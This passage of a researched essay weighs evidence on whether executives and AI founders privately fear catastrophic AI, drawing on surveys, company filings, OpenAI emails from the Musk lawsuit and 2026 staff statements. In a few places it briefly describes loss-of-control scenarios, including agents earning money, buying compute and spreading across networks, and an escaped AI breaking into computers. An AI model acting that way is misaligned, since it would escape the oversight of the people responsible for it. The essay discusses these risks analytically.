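It would also help to ask executives separately how powerful they expect AI to become, because people can expect enormous change without expecting disaster. Dan Schulman, who runs the telephone company Verizon, predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within 18 months. *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting "the collapse of the 21st century in the next five to 10 years", by which he meant that a century's worth of progress would fit into a decade. The quotation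 could be mistaken for a prediction of disaster, and it covers the same period as the Yale survey.

Walsh's interview contains some evidence of what business leaders say to each other. He had just spent two days on the West Coast meeting developers of frontier models, and told Lichtenberg that some leaders think only a disaster will rein AI in. He was more hopeful himself, and said some developers were already pacing the release of their models because of safety concerns. Stuart Russell attributes a similar view about disasters to the unnamed head of an AI company. Walsh didn't name the leaders he was describing or say what sort of disaster they had in mind, but people who advise ordinary companies have evidently heard the idea.

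### What companies tell their shareholders

American public companies disclose their risk factors each year in a report called Form 10-K, and the share that list AI among them has risen very quickly. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, 12% disclosed AI as a material risk in 2023 and 58% in 2024, according to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025). The Conference Board (2025) counted 72% in filings available by mid-August 2025. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reported that the 2025 figure had reached 83% by the following April, presumably because the later count included companies that filed after August. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found that disclosure by large European companies has also risen.

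The risks described in the S&P 500 filings are milder than the jump from 12% to 83% might lead a reader to expect. The most common worry is damage to reputation, which Vien reports includes privacy problems, biased systems and "hallucinations", where a model states something false as fact. The number of health care companies disclosing AI risks rose from 5 to 47, and the number of financial companies rose from 14 to 63. The Conference Board attributes these increases partly to the sensitive data the companies hold.

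*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a much larger study covering more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, had similar findings. The share that mention AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, with legal and competitive risks mentioned most often. Mentions of what the study classes as societal risks also grew, but its examples are cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limitations of AI systems. Many disclosures were generic or lacked detail on what the company was doing about the risk, as one would expect if lawyers were copying a paragraph other companies had started to include.

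A board that feared AI could cause human extinction would still have little reason to say so in an ordinary company's annual report. American rules discourage companies from listing risks that could apply to any business, and extinction applies to all of them about equally. Shareholders in a supermarket chain, for example, also couldn't do much with the warning. Anthropic is in a different position because its own product could be the cause. The absence of catastrophe from other companies' reports therefore doesn't show that their boards are unworried, because here too nobody asked them.

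### Boards, insurers and buyers

Directors could discuss catastrophic risk without disclosing it, but few have a background that would help them assess it. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in AI rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, according to PR Newswire. Over the same period, the share with expertise in technology generally rose from 20% to 51%, and in cybersecurity from 15% to 27%. Directors can ask good questions about AI models without having trained one, but with so few specialists, most boards probably depend on management or outside advisers, who have their own reasons for presenting AI in a particular way.

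Companies often fail to act even on dangers they accept are real. The Conference Board's *As Threats Intensify, Just 27% of Companies Proactively Use Risk Intelligence* (2026) found that nearly 70% of the executives and practitioners surveyed had dedicated teams or specialists, but only 27% of companies proactively used information about emerging threats when making decisions.

A closer comparison is the risk that quantum computers could one day break the encryption that protects most business data. US executive orders require a move to safer encryption by 2030 or 2031. In KPMG's survey of 400 chief executives, 62% said they knew about the risk but didn't yet treat it as a priority, and only 4% had plans to deal with it. This is an ordinary business risk with a deadline and a known remedy. Because extinction risk has neither, we should expect companies to prepare even less for it, including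 those whose executives believe in it.

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a danger, but their decisions about AI coverage don't show whether they expect AI to cause human extinction. Suppose Ruth Adler, the invented cargo insurer, stops covering losses caused by AI navigation software. Her most likely reason is that 300 of the ships she insures run the same software, so one bad update could bring 300 claims in a night. The exclusion would be good evidence that she takes large AI failures seriously. It wouldn't be evidence of her views on extinction, because an insurer has no reason to exclude an event that would leave no one alive to make a claim. For the same reason, continuing to cover AI losses wouldn't show that she thought extinction unlikely.

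The demands companies make when they buy AI could reveal more. Requiring a supplier to keep data private or pay for the model's mistakes protects the customer. A customer that requires outside tests for dangerous capabilities, or pays extra for a supplier with a better safety record, may be protecting other people too. Its willingness to bear the extra cost would be evidence of concern, unless the safer supplier was also more reliable.

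### Spending on AI

Companies are meanwhile buying as much AI as they can use, or more. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reported that nearly four in five chief executives surveyed by KPMG keep AI as a top investment priority for the next three years. Only 9% said current models had been transformational in their organisation. Walsh attributed this to the time it takes to clean up data and change old processes, and said he had yet to meet a chief executive who doubted that AI would eventually improve the business. In KPMG's smaller survey, 35% of chief executives were spending 11% to 20% of their 2026 capital budget on AI.

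Fear of falling behind could explain much of this spending, whatever the executives believe about extinction. In early 2025, Harris Poll asked 500 chief executives in Europe and the United States about AI for Dataiku, which sells AI software. *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs* (Mollman, 2025) reported that 74% said they could lose their job within two years if they failed to deliver measurable business gains from AI. An executive in that position has a strong reason to buy AI now and put off worrying about humanity's long-term future. Adler let AI agents settle small claims without a human check for much the same reason, since two of her competitors already did.

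In the same poll, 94% thought an AI agent could advise on business decisions at least as well as a human board member, a result that bears more directly on loss of control. Dataiku benefits from that answer, and saying that an agent could do this is very different from letting it. But if companies act on the belief, they will be moving towards the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, while most of the executives involved would probably consider it good management.

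### Anthropic's share offering as a test

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after a filing that covered catastrophic dangers as well as ordinary ones. The purchases don't show whether investors took the catastrophic dangers seriously, because an investor who believed every word of the filing would have paid about the same price.

Suppose an investor expects a share to be worth $120 in a year's time if nothing terrible happens. Her alternative is a bank deposit that pays 4% interest. She cares only about how much money she can expect to have, and money is no use to her if humanity is extinct. Let *p* be the chance of extinction during the year and *P* the most that she will pay for the share. At that price, the share and the deposit are equally attractive:

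(1 − *p*) × 120 = (1 − *p*) × 1.04 × *P*

The chance of survival, 1 − *p*, appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving *P* = 120 / 1.04, or about $115, whatever *p* is. Extinction would make both the share and the deposit worthless, so it gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

A disaster that most people survive is different, because a bank deposit keeps its value. If someone used an AI model to help kill thousands of people and the government then closed the company that made it, the company's shares could become worthless while the banks stayed open.

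| What the investor expects during the year | Most she will pay for the share |
|---|---|
| No chance of disaster | $115 |
| A 10% chance of extinction | $115 |
| A 50% chance of extinction | $115 |
| A 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company but leaves the banks open | $104 |

So Anthropic's share price partly reflects how investors rate the risk of lawsuits, regulation and smaller disasters, along with everything else that affects the company's value, but it shows almost nothing about how they rate the risk of extinction.

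Fear of extinction could also affect markets by making people less willing to save. The investor in the example chooses between two ways of saving, but she could instead spend the money on a long holiday, which looks better if she might not live to enjoy her savings. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out at roughly 1% a year. If everybody shared it, people would want about one percentage point more interest to make saving worthwhile. This would push down the price of most investments, and Anthropic's shares might fall further than most because much of their value depends on profits many years away. But inflation and government borrowing can easily move interest rates by a percentage point, so the effect of fear of AI would be very hard to isolate.

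Fear of AI might make AI shares more attractive. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it will soon be extremely powerful has the same reason to expect enormous profits if things go well. She may also buy the shares as a hedge against losing her job to AI.

We might learn something from the investors who expected the shares to do well but refused to buy them because they thought the money would make a catastrophe more likely. Giving up that expected profit would be credible evidence of their concern, but it would barely show in the share price because other buyers would take their place.

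### How much an ordinary company can do

An executive can reasonably rank cybersecurity above extinction, because she can do a great deal about hackers and almost nothing about whether AI kills everyone. If the chief executive of a supermarket chain gave up AI altogether, her company would fall behind its competitors, and the frontier AI companies would lose a tiny share of their revenue and carry on as before. If she put the same effort into securing the chain's payment systems, she might well prevent the worst thing likely to happen to the business that decade. This would be true even if she privately thought the chance of extinction was 20%.

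A company's behaviour is weak evidence of what its executives believe about catastrophic AI risk, because a frightened executive would probably buy the same software and put the same items on the board's agenda as a complacent one.

The defence is weaker for companies acting together. Their purchases supply much of the revenue that pays for frontier AI, and politicians and AI companies would listen to a business association that asked for stronger safety testing. In *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (2026), Cornelia Walther of the Wharton business school argues that the world can't rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent an apocalypse. But each company would bear its share of the burden of acting, while everyone would benefit, including competitors that did nothing. AI companies give a similar reason for continuing to race.

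Some of what companies already do for ordinary reasons may help a little. An AI system that had escaped its makers' control would probably need to break into computers, and better security would make that harder, as it does for human attackers. Keeping a person in charge of important decisions may also help. Adler could restore the human check in her claims process for the cost of a few salaries, although it would be easier for her if her two competitors did the same.

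A lack of influence also doesn't explain why an executive would keep quiet, since speaking up is much easier than giving up AI. If the head of the supermarket chain is worried, she can call her senator and say so, though this might lead to an awkward conversation with her AI supplier. There is no public count of how many executives have done this.

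## What AI founders and executives wrote to one another

Surveys and company filings reveal little about what executives privately fear, but the founders of OpenAI left better evidence. They argued for years by email and text message about who should build powerful AI, and one of them kept a journal. Much of this material became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the others.

### Why the messages became public

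Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, with claims including fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and send any damages to the nonprofit.

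The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their verdict on 18 May, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether his accusations were true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

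The evidence of what the founders believed or promised each other therefore comes from the exhibits, not the verdict. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. OpenAI had already published some of the emails on its website to support its side.

### A counterweight to Google, 2015–2016

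On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering if it was possible "to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong whose author checked each email against the court's copies.

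Altman didn't explain why anyone would want to stop AI. He presumably either thought it was dangerous or knew that Musk did.

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. The lab would build the first general AI and spread its power among individuals, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including the two of them and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all." In October, while asking Musk for money, Altman proposed that he and Musk form a Safety Board to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

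Musk described his own fear in another email to Altman that November, which discussed the lab's structure, pay and name. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes him writing that if he really believed this was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief". He offered to spend time on the lab even at the expense of Tesla and SpaceX. He also suggested naming the lab Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

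A New York Times account, which a commenter quotes under *OpenAI Email Archives*, may help explain why Google worried Musk so much. In it, Google's co-founder Larry Page said at a party that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk has told versions of this story himself, and it reflects well on him. But if it is roughly right, he feared both that Google would have too much power and that the man in charge wouldn't much mind if AI replaced people.

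Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 to object to OpenAI's plan to give its research away. He said there were good arguments that this was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. In the compilation's copy of the email, Hassabis writes that openness won't magically solve "the safety problem", while The Verge's copy has "the AI problem". The compilation is probably right, since its author checked the wording and the rest of the email is about danger.

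Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, understood the worry to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after forwarding the email.

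This is one of the few early exchanges about how AI might escape control, and it quickly turned to competition. Openness helped OpenAI recruit, so Hassabis had a business reason to object to it as well as a safety one.

Seven weeks later Brockman asked Musk how much to pay new researchers, listing what Google, Facebook and Apple were offering. Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

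### "Absolute control of AGI", 2017

By 2017 the founders had decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost billions of dollars, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control of it at the start. In August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between and later joined OpenAI's board, sent Musk a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's views. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". Musk called this very annoying and told her to encourage them to start a company.

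OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September call in which Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" almost certainly means existential risk. OpenAI published the notes mainly to show that Musk had agreed to a for-profit company, so the remark is somewhat better evidence than one a lawyer had picked out because it was frightening.

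On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI (2024) published a copy. The two men said they had held back important concerns because they were "afraid of harming the relationship". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he said he didn't want this, his behaviour in the negotiation suggested otherwise. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they told him. "So do we." They argued that it would make no sense to prevent one dictatorship by creating the conditions for another.

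In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their own decisions, and compared this to AI experts dismissing safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the two men made a firm commitment to stay. He was by far its largest donor, and they must have known that their email might lose OpenAI his money. That they sent it anyway is good evidence that they cared about who controlled AGI, though they also had ordinary reasons not to want Musk as their boss.

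It also shows how much people can hold back in private. The four founders had written to each other for almost two years about the fate of the world, but had avoided one of their most serious disagreements because it was awkward. Someone who read only their earlier emails would not have known about it.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal should be better evidence than his emails, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone in it. Musk's lawyers obtained it for the case. In one entry he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg dates the entry to September 2017, while PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* dates it to August. Brockman thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics".

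In roughly the same weeks as he was telling Musk that nobody should have absolute control of AGI, Brockman was also thinking about becoming a billionaire. Holding that view is compatible with wanting to be rich. Before the trial, he told Musk's lawyers that wealth was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he told the jury OpenAI's mission had always come first.

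An entry from 6 November 2017 caused Brockman the most trouble. He wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that he had described his commitment as "a lie", but he was worrying that he might break a promise, not admitting to a lie. He also wrote, however, that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him in the end.

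The same entry touches on whether Musk believed his own warnings. Brockman had been talking to Zilis about where OpenAI could find billions of dollars, and noted that Musk wasn't going to risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If he really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", the entry continues, "then why not?" It isn't clear whether Brockman or Zilis raised this question, but whoever did knew Musk well and had noticed that his spending didn't match the danger he described. Outsiders now ask the same question about the heads of AI companies.

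The best-known extracts from the journal are about money, control and honesty, and contain almost nothing about AI killing people. But Musk's lawyers were searching hundreds of pages for signs of deception, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages from the entries they had quoted.

### After the founders fell out, 2018–2023

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a "path of certain failure relative to Google" and threatened to distance himself from it publicly. Brockman replied that night with a plan for expansion. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said they should put more effort into safety and the problem of controlling AI. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI and was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

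This is about as plain as the founders' emails get on extinction. *OpenAI Email Archives* omits the bullet points in which it appears, so readers have to go to OpenAI's own copy. Brockman also wrote there that he believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, and that he hoped to employ 900 people by the end of 2020. He was writing to a donor he was about to lose, and his email presented OpenAI as the answer to the danger it described.

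Musk left the board the following month. Zilis texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that it felt irresponsible not to try. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. In April she passed on word from Altman that OpenAI's progress on the video game Dota was apparently making some staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than expected.

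That December, Musk told the remaining founders that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or they should forget it. He wrote that, unfortunately, "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name in the copy on its website, but The Verge published it from the trial exhibit.

By October 2022 Musk was complaining to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch". Altman showed Zilis a draft of his reply, which defended the company's capped-profit structure partly on the grounds that it "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The text Musk received, as The Verge quotes it, doesn't contain those words. Altman seems to have cut them, for unknown reasons.

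In February 2023 Altman called Musk his hero and told him that his public attacks on OpenAI really hurt. In his reply, quoted by Roytburg, Musk apologised for being hurtful, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". The next month Musk founded a competitor, xAI, and two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI points out that the pause would have applied only to OpenAI, because no other company had a system at that level. At the trial the judge remarked that Musk, despite these risks, was building a company in exactly the same field.

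### Three fears

The founders feared at least three things: that AI would escape human control, that a rival would control it, and that they would lose the race to build it. Only the first is clearly a fear of AI itself. The table lists eight of the messages and the fears that appear in each.

| Message | What the writer wanted | AI escaping control | A rival controlling AI | Losing the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
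| Altman to Musk, May 2015 | Support for a new lab | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Hassabis to Musk, January 2016 | Less open research | Probably | Possibly | No sign |
| Musk to Brockman, February 2016 | Higher pay for recruits | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Sutskever and Brockman to Musk and Altman, September 2017 | Limits on Musk's control | In passing | Yes | No sign |
| Brockman to Musk, January 2018 | Musk's continued support | Yes | No sign | Yes |
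| Zilis to Musk, February 2018 | Action to slow Hassabis | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |
| Musk to OpenAI's founders, December 2018 | Much faster fundraising | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Musk to Altman, February 2023 | To justify his attacks on OpenAI | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

In these messages, fear of a rival appears more clearly and more often than fear of AI. A PC Gamer journalist who went through all the released documents had a similar impression, finding almost everyone at OpenAI "obsessed" with Hassabis.

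Several sentences could express all three fears at once. When Musk wrote that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", the "mind" could have meant a machine that nobody controls or a company that controls the machine. He was also trying to outbid DeepMind for staff at the time. Readers will find in the sentence whichever motive they already attribute to him, whether fear of extinction or hatred of losing.

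Zilis's text about slowing Hassabis is similarly ambiguous. She may have thought that DeepMind was moving too fast to keep its AI under control, that Hassabis would use it to dominate everyone else, or that Musk's own projects would fall too far behind. She asked Musk to slow only one developer, which is weak evidence against the first motive, because someone whose main fear was AI escaping control would presumably want every developer to slow down. In the same conversation, Musk said he planned to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla to work on AI there.

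Fear of AI itself is a reason to build it slowly or not at all, while fear of a rival is a reason to build it faster. But the first fear can also lead to the second. If Musk thought that AI would destroy humanity unless careful people built it, and that Page was not careful, then his fear of AI would have made him fear Google winning. Brockman's line about everyone dying is unusual because he says directly that winning isn't enough.

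### Messages from other companies

The lawsuit was about OpenAI, so it exposed other companies' messages only where they had some connection to OpenAI. On DeepMind, it produced Hassabis's email of January 2016 and a rumour that Zilis passed to Musk in July 2018. She wrote that some of Hassabis's senior colleagues had met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that they could talk away from him, and said she had heard this from Altman and another friend. A court exhibit proves that Zilis wrote this, but the story itself is gossip about a competitor.

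In texts from 2024 and 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warns Musk that a letter supporting Musk's lawsuit has leaked, and Musk asks whether Zuckerberg would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft appears in early negotiations over cheap computing. These exchanges are about business and don't mention catastrophe. Anthropic was not a party to the case, and Amodei's leaked memo was not about catastrophe either. This evidence doesn't show whether executives at these companies write to one another about extinction.

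The trial also covered the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, which might have shown whether directors were worried about safety. But the judge excluded the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of his dismissal, according to Atkins (2026) in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*, so the jury never saw an obvious source of evidence on that question.

### From the messages to beliefs

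The table can't show how often the founders thought about each fear, because the two sides' lawyers picked the exhibits. Each side told the jury that it had wanted AGI to benefit humanity and that the other had wanted to control it. Both therefore had more reason to produce messages about the danger of one person having too much power than messages about AI escaping control. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die as a result* reported that the judge quickly stopped Musk's side when they said in court that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence".

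The writers also wanted things from each other. If Altman had thought the danger was slight in May 2015 but hoped for Musk's money, he would have written much the same email, because Musk was already known for his fear of AI. Within a year Zuckerberg was publicly calling that fear "hysterical". The mission also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. When DeepMind tried to win back the new recruits with large offers, Altman reported that the recruits were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman said in his deposition that he had hoped introducing Musk to potential recruits would persuade them to join.

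Most of the messages are also old. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and six months later Brockman expected to have broadly solved safety in about three years. Both were wrong, and people who were that wrong about the technology have probably changed their minds about its dangers since, in one direction or the other. Musk and Sutskever have left OpenAI, so their emails are poor evidence of what its leaders think now.

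Altman and Musk were emailing about these dangers in 2015, before OpenAI had a product, customers or shares to sell. The theory that AI companies invented the danger to make their chatbots sound powerful can't explain those emails, though the theory that the danger helped attract donors and researchers still can. Whether today's public warnings are sincere is a separate question, but any answer has to account for the earlier private ones.

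The most convincing messages are those that had no obvious benefit for the writer. Sutskever and Brockman risked most of their funding to object to Musk's control. Sutskever brought up existential risk during a discussion of company law, on a call with people who already agreed with him. These examples, and the issues the founders were willing to argue about for months, make it likely that by 2017, at least Sutskever, Brockman and Musk really believed AGI could decide humanity's future.

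It is much less clear how likely they thought catastrophe was. In February 2016 Musk put DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically. Both numbers were about who would win, and in the same emails he gave no figure for the chance that AI would kill everyone.

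## What staff report hearing inside AI companies, and what keeps others silent

The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit contain little about what people at AI companies have told one another about catastrophe since 2023. The main evidence for that period is testimony from employees. Much of the testimony that people now quote comes from the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

### Coxon's resignation

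Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This work makes models more capable, so he was not one of Anthropic's safety researchers. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

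In his posts, Coxon predicted that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire power and resources (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said the people building this technology sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to TechSpot, he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic, his other employer, understood them well and raced anyway. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the world might need costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

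The next day Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He still owned shares in OpenAI. A ban on more capable models would presumably lower their value, so he was arguing against his own financial interest there too.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes looked like "excessive paranoia", which helped people justify pushing ahead. So when he accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, he seems to have meant the race itself.

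### "Express fear privately"

In the same thread, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". This statement matters most for the gap between what they say in private and in public. It contains at least five claims, each of which would need different evidence to confirm.

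| Part of the claim | What would confirm it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon heard senior people express fear | Another person who was present, or written messages | His word, and colleagues who supported his account in general terms |
| Those people speak more mildly to the press | Drafts or notes showing stronger wording that they removed | None from this episode |
| They do so in order to sound sensible | An executive's own explanation | Coxon's reading of their motives |
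| The same people do both | Names, so that others could compare what each person said in each setting | None |
| Many of them do it | An anonymous survey of executives and senior researchers | None |

Coxon directly witnessed what executives said, but not their motives. An executive who sounds calmer in an interview may want to seem sensible, may have taken a lawyer's advice, or may have been more frightened on the evening Coxon was listening. Journalists may also have cut the gloomiest remarks from the interview.

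If he spent four months at Anthropic, where he says the stakes are well understood, he spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI. Most of his conversations with colleagues therefore took place at OpenAI, where he says many people haven't absorbed the stakes. The four months are also disputed. According to paddo, the Daily Caller reported that he arrived in July, which would leave ten weeks at most, and some critics say six.

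A pretraining researcher who has been at a company for a few months may have had few private conversations with its executives. The phrase "executives and senior researchers" covers both the chief executive and senior colleagues on the researcher's own team, and Coxon is much more likely to have heard from the colleagues. He may also have heard executives speak at company-wide meetings, which are private only in that no journalists attend. Stuart Russell's stories about unnamed chief executives are consistent with Coxon's claim, but they are hearsay.

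### Colleagues who agreed

Anthropic employees began to reply the same night. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger leads the team that works on this problem, so he was admitting that his own work was falling short, though any team leader has a reason to say that their problem is hard and needs more people.

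Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, posted a longer thread "in a personal capacity". He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or similarly bad outcomes, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing developers who would build AI less safely or abuse it. He said current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behavior but cannot align them robustly. Insofar as there was a plan, he said, it was to make AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors.

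The three men's claims differed more than most coverage implied. Coxon wrote about everyone dying by the end of the decade, which was a little over three years away. Hubinger's 10% figure covered ten years. If he thought the risk was the same every year, that would mean a chance of just over 3% by the end of 2029, although he may well think the danger is greater in some years than in others. Marks included outcomes other than extinction and gave no probability. An employee could agree with Marks and still think Coxon was exaggerating.

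Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The word "broadly" leaves open which parts Benton would have changed. None of these replies confirmed that particular executives say one thing to journalists and another to colleagues.

#### Are senior people more worried?

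Marks's remark about seniority may matter more than Hubinger's number, because it is about executives as a group and comes from someone who works with some of them. It also supports part of Coxon's claim, since Marks would have had trouble forming this impression if senior staff kept their concerns to themselves.

Senior staff may be more worried because they know more. They see unreleased models and internal test results before most of their colleagues do, and if this is what frightens them, outsiders should be more worried too. But the pattern could also come from who joined when. Anthropic presented itself from the start as a company concerned about safety, so its earliest employees probably included an unusually large share of people who already feared AI. Later recruits may have come for the salary or the interesting work. The early employees would now be senior, and more worried than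 everyone else even if they had learned nothing alarming since they joined.

Comparing people who joined in the same year would help separate these explanations. If those who were later promoted were more worried than those who weren't, access to information would look like a better explanation. Marks wrote about AI developers in general, but he may have meant mainly the safety researchers he knows, so a senior salesperson might not fit the pattern.

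TechSpot attributed the remark about senior employees to Coxon, apparently by mistake, since the same remark appears in Marks's thread. Someone who read both would think two people had noticed the pattern independently.

#### Who disagreed

No senior employee at either company seems to have publicly disputed Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe. The best-known objections came from outside the companies. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". His department was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

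Both men were disputing the danger itself. Marcus could be right that AI won't kill everyone, and Coxon could still be right that the people who build it fear it will. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who criticised the Anthropic posts, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway recursive self-improvement. The story is second-hand, but if it's true, the engineer was wrong despite being sincere and close to the technology.

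Employees who thought Coxon was wrong also had reasons to stay quiet. Speaking up would have meant contradicting a senior colleague such as Hubinger in front of tens of millions of people, and defending their employer just as it was preparing to sell shares. The lack of public dissent is therefore only weak evidence that everyone agreed.

### OpenAI staff and Axios's unnamed sources

Several people at OpenAI also made public statements that month, some before Coxon's posts and some after. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the systems of the next few years would probably drive more and more of their own development, and he called for "extreme caution". Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures, described in a personal essay how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI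 race* (2026), he wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". Julie Steele, who works on safety, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

These statements are milder than Hubinger's. Steele recommended a policy, Pachocki urged caution, and Ball described a loss of control that humanity might survive. The difference fits Coxon's description of OpenAI as the company whose staff had taken in less of the danger, but OpenAI's staff may also be just as frightened and choose their words more carefully.

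Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official, was about to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The Next Web reports that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", in which most people could die. His appointment means he is not entirely an outsider, but he was not describing what he had heard at OpenAI.

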